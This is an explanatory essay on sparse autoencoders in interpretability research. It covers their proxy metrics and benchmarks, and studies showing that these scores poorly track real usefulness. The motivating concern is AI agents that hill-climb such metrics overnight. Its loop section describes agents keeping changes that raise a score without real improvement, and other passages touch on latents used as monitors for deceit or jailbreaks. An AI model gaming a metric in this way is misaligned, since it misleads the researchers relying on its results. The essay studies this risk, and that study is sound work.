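# What sparse autoencoder metrics teach about automating interpretability research

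## What are sparse autoencoders, and how could an AI agent work on them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Since 2023, SAEs have been among the most popular tools in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers have published many improved versions and judged most of them by a few scores that a computer can produce in minutes. AI agents can now do the same work, repeatedly changing the method, training it and checking the score for hours without supervision. Whether this leads to better interpretability depends on what the scores measure.

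### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer updates the list, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Each neuron supplies one number, so the obvious way to interpret a model is to look at which text makes each neuron active.

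Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and usually explain it by superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had worked out on artificial examples. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations seldom interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most text. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing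 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons have only three pairs, so the model gains nothing in this example, but 512 neurons have 130,816 pairs.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the view that neurons are unreadable, arguing that most of the apparent jumble comes from bad tools and a lack of imagination. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and to Cammarata it looks like a detector of pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according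 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. If Cammarata is right, part of the case for SAEs weakens, because their developers assumed that neurons really do mix unrelated meanings.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one activation, the list of numbers x, and computes two things:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a learned offset, b_enc. It then applies σ, usually the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output z has one entry for each latent, that is, for each entry in the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than there are numbers in x: Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds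 up the results and a further offset to get x̂, an attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the active latents, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on that sum. Without the penalty, the SAE could activate thousands of latents at once, and the rewritten activation would be no easier to read than the original.

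Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with offsets of −4, −4 and −0.2. The decoder's offset is zero and λ is 0.1. Before the ReLU, the latents' values are 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 4 = 0 and 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, so z = (0, 0, 4.8). The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.48, so the loss is 0.52. The SAE could have rebuilt x perfectly from the other two latents, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but training favours the single latent because the penalty for using those two would have been 0.70.

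Suppose the model actually represents "red" and "triangle" as separate concepts, along (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The SAE has instead learned a latent for red triangles. This describes the model incorrectly but gives a lower loss than the correct description would, so the loss can't reveal the mistake.

Early results on real models still looked very good. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary is active on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues did this work, later extracted millions of latents from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Those that Willison picked out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* include one for sycophantic praise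 and another for sarcastic praise. Such latents are attractive for safety because a person who could monitor one for flattery or deceit would not have to rely on what the model writes about itself. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June introduced another variant.

### Scoring without an answer key

Grading an SAE properly would require comparing its latents with the concepts the model actually uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work, as error on unseen data guides most of machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on information theory, did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked. The team instead combined reading latents by hand, counting how often latents were active, checking reconstruction and testing on toy models with known answers.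 A year later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *SAEBench* that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

The field instead used proxy metrics, which take little compute and stand in for the quality people care about. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once, which was 1 in the example above. Reconstruction error is the distance between x and x̂. Since an SAE can nearly always reduce this error by using more active latents, researchers compare methods at equal L0 and count a new design as progress if its error is lower.

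Loss recovered measures the same fidelity by its effect on the language model. Researchers swap x̂ in for x while the model runs and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. If H_orig is 3, H* is 3.5 and H₀ is 8, the SAE has recovered 90% of the loss.

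None of these numbers depends on whether a latent means anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the paper that followed the 2024 post, gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that could in theory reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time, but would be a lookup table and provide no insight at all. Feature absorption is a more ordinary case. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept has to activate both on the word "pig". If it learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs" instead, it only has to activate one. This lowers L0, but anyone who relies on the mammal latent to detect mammals will miss pigs.

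The autointerp score is meant to measure meaning. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of the latent. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, shows a GPT-2 latent with the automatic label "mentions of low-cost products and services". A language model then gets the description and a shuffled set of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. In SAEBench's version, the set has ten random passages and four that activate the latent, so a model that always answered "inactive" would score about 71%.

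Random passages are also an easy test of a latent's description. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages contain "stop" in any other context, so the error will rarely lower the description's score.

### What makes the scores cheap

None of these scores requires human labels. L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered require only ordinary text and a graphics card. Autointerp used to be expensive because the older method, simulation, had a language model predict a latent's activity on every token. EleutherAI instead had the model judge only whether a whole passage activates the latent, which cut the prompt from about 24,000 tokens to under 800 for five passages. In July 2024 the group estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents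 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, against about $200,000 by earlier methods. Part of that saving comes from the cheaper model. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (kh4dien, 2024) specifies that the $200,000 was a price "with Claude". EleutherAI's own pipeline cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the price with Claude fell by a factor of more than twenty.

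### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues were dissatisfied with the proxies, so they built SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes it as the de facto standard but finds serious fault with some of its tests. The suite includes loss recovered, autointerp, a measure of absorption, and a test of unlearning, which uses latents to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The other four tests are meant to measure whether latents match concepts people chose in advance.

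Sparse probing takes a concept with labelled examples, such as a profession or a programming language, and finds the few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without that concept. It then tests how well a simple classifier can identify the concept from those latents alone, often just one.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that somebody has deliberately spoiled. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The test sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and checks how well the classifier then tells professors from nurses on balanced data:

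SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the spoiled classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 81% and A_oracle is 95%, the score is 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data with several classes. It removes the latents for one class at a time, and the score is high when that class's classifier loses accuracy and the classifiers for other classes do not.

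RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues took from earlier work, tests whether editing latents can change one fact in a model's output without changing others. For example, it transfers selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks that the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids side effects.

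For an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the full suite takes about 110 minutes on one consumer graphics card, after a one-off set-up of two and a half hours. RAVEL takes 45 of those minutes, and the basic scores, which include L0 and loss recovered, take nine. Leaving training time aside, the card could run either the basic scores 80 times or the full suite six times in a twelve-hour night, so anyone in a hurry will be drawn to the basic scores.

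### The loop

Software can carry out the work of improving an SAE by these numbers. An agent proposes a change, edits the code, trains the SAE and computes the score. It keeps the change if the score went up, discards it otherwise, and then starts again. This process is called hill-climbing, and an agent that does all of it with little human help is an automated researcher.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *karpathy/autoresearch*, a minimal version of the loop for training small language models, in which each round trains for five minutes. freeCodeCamp reports that the agent found about 20 changes that improved the model in roughly 700 experiments over about two days. In 2026 the interpretability researcher David Chanin set Claude, Anthropic's model, to work on SAEs in the same way. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how he left it overnight with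 a synthetic benchmark and found a much higher score in the morning.

The step that keeps or discards a change needs a single number, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that their eight metrics cannot be meaningfully combined, since any weighting would be arbitrary. Whoever sets up the loop must choose one metric or invent the weights, and that choice determines what counts as an improvement in every later experiment.

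Users of Karpathy's project soon began to worry that running so many experiments could "spoil" the validation set, the data set aside for scoring, according to VentureBeat. If an agent tries hundreds of changes and keeps whichever do best on the same data, some will win because they suit the quirks of that data. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Low reconstruction error at a given L0 may go along with readable latents when nobody is optimizing hard for it. When an agent is, some of the winning changes will improve the score without making the latents more readable, as the latent for red triangles did.

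Human researchers worked to improve these scores for a couple of years, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the gains did not reliably carry over to practical performance. Agents can optimize scores much faster. The question is what properties a score and the checks around it would need before people could safely hand agents that optimize it interpretability and other alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

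## What went wrong when people chased sparse autoencoder scores?

Seven new or revised SAE designs came out between April and December 2024. Their developers justified them mainly by lower reconstruction error at a given L0. When researchers tested SAEs on practical tasks in early 2025, much simpler methods usually did better.

### The race for lower error

The original ReLU design had a known flaw called shrinkage. The design's penalty grows with the value of each active latent, so training pushes those values below what the best reconstruction needs. In the red-triangle example, a value of 5 would rebuild x exactly, but 4.95 gives a lower loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) addressed this by deciding which latents are active separately from estimating how active each one is. OpenAI researchers published TopK in June 2024. It drops the penalty and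 keeps only the k largest latents for each token. JumpReLU and BatchTopK followed in July. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, researchers typically justified a new design mainly by its trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and results on interpretability were often inconclusive. When they ran seven designs through SAEBench, BatchTopK clearly ranked first on reconstruction at L0 below 100, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the penalty during training) and ReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the designs were about equal.

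This ranking did not hold on the other tests. Gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than p-annealing SAEs but did worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs, which came last on reconstruction, had the best single-latent probing scores once L0 passed 200, though probing scores varied little between designs. The newer designs beat ReLU on five of the eight metrics, so the year's work had brought improvements, but lower reconstruction error was a poor guide to what they were.

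The Matryoshka SAE stood out, though it reconstructed slightly worse than its rivals. It trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Suppose a "mammal" latent is among the first m₁ and a "pig" latent is not. If the "mammal" latent were inactive on pigs, the smallest dictionary would have nothing to represent them with, so training favours a latent that is active on all mammals.

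At L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of SAEBench's eight metrics. As dictionaries grew, absorption got worse in the other designs but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. Choosing designs by reconstruction alone would have ruled them out. Two of their five wins were on SCR and TPP, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later advised against using, so the absorption result is the better evidence. Even with Matryoshka training, a second run may not produce the same useful latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

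### Probing against logistic regression

While SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with each other, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them with methods that don't use SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets for probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected SAEs to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

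For each dataset, they ran Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on the text and took the activation at the last token. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the property, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The main baseline was a logistic regression on the raw activation, and four other standard classifiers were also used as baselines. The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

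With many SAEs to try, one of them will beat the baseline on some test set by luck. To guard against this, the team chose a method for each dataset before seeing any test results. They picked whichever did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. Under this approach, which they called the "quiver of arrows", SAE probes are worth adding only if they improve the test scores.

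Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not raise the average test score when data was scarce or unbalanced, and lowered it slightly when data was plentiful and balanced. In the latter case, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Where labels were wrong or the test data had shifted, validation scores would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

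One latent with the automatic description "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent is not active on the French phrase. The autointerp score would not reveal this, because the random passages in its test seldom mention living rooms in any language. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) looked for such gaps by generating new text similar to the text that activates a latent. Of 1,347 latents with autointerp scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. That is only 6%, but someone using one of those latents as a monitor could not tell from its score that it had this problem.

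Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat baselines. Anthropic's result came from one dataset and used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both methods used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token but the baseline still had only the last one. The team then built a baseline that could also use every token, by learning which ones to attend to. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent wins had come from limiting the baseline to the last token.

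In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they looked hard for a baseline, and that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" For example, one latent seemed to show that many labels were wrong in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many were wrong, as a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. But ordinary logistic regression flagged the same kind of mistake, although the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

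They also ran the probing test on eight designs, from the 2023 original to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction error had fallen over the fourteen months the designs spanned.

### Steering against a prompt

Researchers also hoped to use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations as it writes. With an SAE, the direction is a chosen latent's. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Gemma, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

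One simple alternative was difference-in-means, which averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Prompting was even simpler. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most methods could detect each concept in a text.

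| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the SAE's own latents, but these descriptions were often poor. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection therefore came from bad descriptions, and a better latent usually existed. This vindicates the SAE only modestly, because a classifier that just counted words scored 0.914. Choosing better latents also slightly lowered the steering score.

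Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have since selected and described latents with their own supervised method, and SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. That is far better than the original result and suggests that the original evaluation underrated SAEs. But prompting had beaten LoRA comfortably. SAEs were also supposed to find concepts by themselves, so needing supervision for each concept removes some of their appeal.

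If the autointerp score measured something that matters for steering, SAEs with higher scores should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared every pair. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.298 between autointerp score and steering performance. The SAE with the higher autointerp score steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and there was no reliable agreement at an L0 of 320 or above.

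Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best by amplifying one at a time and keeping those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the SAEs' selected latents, the correlation between autointerp and steering was about zero. So the autointerp score helps a little in choosing an SAE, but it apparently doesn't help predict how well that SAE's best latents will steer.

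### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in SAEs, published its own negative results on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who included the developer of the Gated design, had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including requests that a user has disguised with a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards).

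The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on this unfamiliar data. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training set well. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new examples of the familiar kinds. But on the unfamiliar data it did distinctly worse than the linear probe, although the team had predicted it would do better.

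They tried to improve the SAEs by training them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction, and this also did worse than a probe on the original activation. That suggests the SAE lost information about harmful intent regardless of which latents were chosen.

Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. They did not call SAEs useless. They advised researchers who continued working on them to spend much less effort optimising the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs fail at real tasks.

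Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes, because nothing guarantees that a classifier using a few concepts will generalise better than one using all the available information. On this view, the experiment tested a guess about classifiers and provided little evidence about SAEs. Neel Nanda replied that the decision had rested on several failures together. He said a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concept or that harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model.

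Marks seems right that losing to a linear probe does not prove the latents wrong. But that result still matters to anyone who wants to catch harmful requests, because the linear probe works better and takes less compute. The worse result on x̂ is also harder to dismiss, because that probe could use every latent's contribution and did not depend on the guess about sparse classifiers.

### Scores that random models could match

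The practical failures left open whether the scores measured anything about the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained SAEs on them. In many settings, especially in the larger models, autointerp and reconstruction scores were similar to those for the trained models. Autointerp scores did fall to about chance in a control in which the team fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

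The likely explanation is that text already has structure that SAEs can pick up. Most words are rare, and a random network still maps the same word to similar activations. In the random models, the latents tended to be active on one or a few particular tokens. Such latents are easy to describe and predict, so they get high scores. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. The average autointerp score did not reflect the difference.

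A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. The paper first used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 features, while TopK matched 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK matched 43% of the features, and the other three matched only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

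SAEBench had ranked BatchTopK above TopK for reconstruction. The test with artificial features shows that SAEs with the same reconstruction score can differ fivefold in how much of the ground truth they recover. It does not show that TopK is the better design for language models, because the artificial features were independent of each other and real concepts are not.

On Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, the team compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. The main scores were close, at 0.87 against 0.90 for autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, which tests editing one fact without disturbing others. But the closest matches mostly came from the least restrictive control, in which each latent's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.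 This still leaves a lot of room to learn, because a direction can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that started at right angles to it.

Completely frozen directions are the more telling control, and they affected the metrics differently. Explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and RAVEL from a little over 0.7 to around 0.6, so both scores reflect some learning. Sparse probing at an L0 of 225 scored 0.70 whether the directions were trained or frozen. For almost any concept, a dictionary with more than 70,000 latents will contain some that happen to track it. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, and they leave open the value of SAEs themselves.

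Some of these scores also improve very little with more training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing training from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the autointerp score from 0.659 to 0.683 and the single-latent probing score from 0.719 to 0.735. The SAEs had nearly 2,000 latents active at once, far more than people normally use, so the result may not hold for ordinary SAEs.

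### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

Most of the negative results concern concepts the researchers had named in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that working with known concepts is the wrong use of SAEs. To detect harmful requests, researchers can collect examples and train a probe. When they don't yet know what is wrong with a model, they have no examples to collect, but an SAE at least offers a list of candidates to read through.

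The DeepMind team found through their SAE probes that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. They cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probes that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed from a punctuation latent that the AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end in a full stop than the human ones. But they could have found this without the SAE, by running their logistic regression over a large body of text and looking at which tokens it responded to most.

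Marks makes a narrower claim that may hold up better, which is that SAEs can help when a person knows what a classifier should ignore but has no data that isolates it. In the SCR test, for example, the professors are all male and the nurses are all female. The person can read the descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and switch off those about gender. Here too, a crude alternative worked well, which was to delete gendered words from the text. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but maintains that there will be harder cases with no such shortcut.

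The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match items across formal proof languages. When matching from Lean 4, the latents beat the model's raw activations by 0.034 for Isabelle, 0.141 for Metamath and 0.303 for HOL Light, and beat a string-based baseline in all three. On seven programming languages, the latents did about as well as raw activations or worse, and did worse than the string-based baseline every time. The proof results are among the better evidence for SAEs because they include baseline comparisons that earlier successes lacked. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new training objective on 113 labelled concepts and found no improvement in sparse probing, though it compared only one matched pair of SAEs.

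### Wrong metric or missing baseline?

The architecture race went wrong because its metric, reconstruction at equal L0, cannot distinguish the true features from another dictionary that compresses the data as well. The papers did use older designs as baselines, but comparing more SAEs would not have exposed this problem. Autointerp scores are also flawed because they favour latents that track a single word and barely penalise a latent for the cases it misses. Smith and colleagues add that the usual average weights all latents equally, however often they are active, so an SAE can score well while its most active latents are uninterpretable.

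The claims that SAEs were useful for probing went wrong because they lacked baselines. AUC on unseen data is a sound way to judge a classifier, and some of the SAE probes were good classifiers. But nobody could tell whether the SAE had contributed anything until somebody ran logistic regression on the same activations with access to the same tokens. Sparse probing as a measure of SAE quality had both a missing baseline and a weak metric. A score of 0.70 looked like evidence of learned concepts until random directions also scored 0.70, which showed that the metric was weak. AxBench's low detection score had a different problem, since it came mostly from bad descriptions and made SAEs look worse than they were.

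A missing baseline is easier to fix than a metric that tracks the wrong thing. Kantamneni and colleagues added missing baselines several times within one project, and each time their conclusion changed. A metric that tracks the wrong thing has to be replaced, and they concede that probing performance, which they think is better than reconstruction error, is still a proxy.

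## Can the benchmarks tell a better sparse autoencoder from a worse one?

Checking a metric requires SAEs of known quality, which we can't get from language models. In 2026, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Chanin, the researcher who set Claude to work on SAEs, built a benchmark from artificial activations, so they knew every concept in advance. Later that year, Chanin used it, along with SAEs trained on a real language model, to audit SAEBench, which he had helped Karvonen and colleagues build. Most of SAEBench's metrics roughly agreed on very different SAEs, but few could distinguish similar ones. Two metrics, SCR and TPP, sometimes gave better SAEs lower scores.

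### Artificial activations with an answer key

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, start from 16,384 features. A feature here is a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and it stands in for one concept. For each sample, a program picks at random which features are active and how strongly, then adds them up:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength in this sample, N is 16,384 and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are active in an average sample, and the other strengths are zero. An SAE trains only on the sums, without access to the features.

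Many earlier experiments of this kind used fewer than ten independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their features overlap, form hierarchies and occur together, to resemble a language model more closely. Overlap is unavoidable when 16,384 directions share 768 dimensions, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. For the hierarchy, they arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as its siblings, much as dogs and birds are both animals but no animal is both. They also added a random pattern that makes some features more likely to appear together. Feature frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do, from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

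The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The benchmark is quick and exact, which suits an AI agent, and it is the one Chanin left Claude working on overnight.

Two scores compare the trained SAE with the true features. MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, measures whether the directions match. It pairs latents with features one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and averages the similarity of the pairs:

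MCC = (1/m) Σ |w_j · d_i|

Here w_j is a latent's decoder direction, d_i is the direction of the feature paired with it, both have length 1, and m is the number of pairs. In the earlier example, "red" lies along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1). An SAE with latents along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) matches them with cosine similarities of 1 and 0.8, so its MCC is 0.9. Random directions would score roughly 0.15 on the full benchmark, given how much its features overlap.

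F1 measures how well each latent's activity indicates the presence of the feature it matches best. Suppose a latent is active on 100 samples, 60 of which contain the feature, and the feature appears in 80 samples in total. The latent's precision is 60/100 = 0.6 and its recall is 60/80 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.67. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

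### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, lists the scores of five designs at an L0 of 25:

| Design | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| ReLU with penalty | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

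Retraining with five seeds hardly changed these numbers. The standard deviation of F1 was below 0.005 for every design, so the gaps between most designs are real.

Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has the worst F1. Its encoder picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left until it has used up its quota of latents. The other designs choose all their latents in a single calculation.

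Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested what the extra steps were doing by fixing the number of features and varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap grew, the other designs explained less of the variance, which makes sense because the problem was harder. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. When thousands of directions overlap, many different combinations add up to nearly the same activation. A step-by-step search is good at finding one of these combinations, but not necessarily the one that produced the activation. Anyone who chose designs by reconstruction error at equal L0, as most of the field did in 2024, would have ranked Matching Pursuit first and Matryoshka fourth.

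Even when the true features are known, it isn't always clear which SAE is better. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka still leads BatchTopK on F1 (0.860 to 0.818), but BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC (0.753 to 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's drop at low L0 to latents that are almost never active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic regressions on the activations, with the right answers as labels, to detect each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The average F1 was 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The SAEs fell short even though the artificial features are simple directions by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that the SAEs themselves are the bottleneck, whereas some defenders of SAEs attribute poor results to the language models, which may not store concepts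 as simple directions. Their conclusion seems right for this setting, though training pushes an SAE to mix features when it has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and real models may also have unhelpful representations.

### The same SAE scored five times

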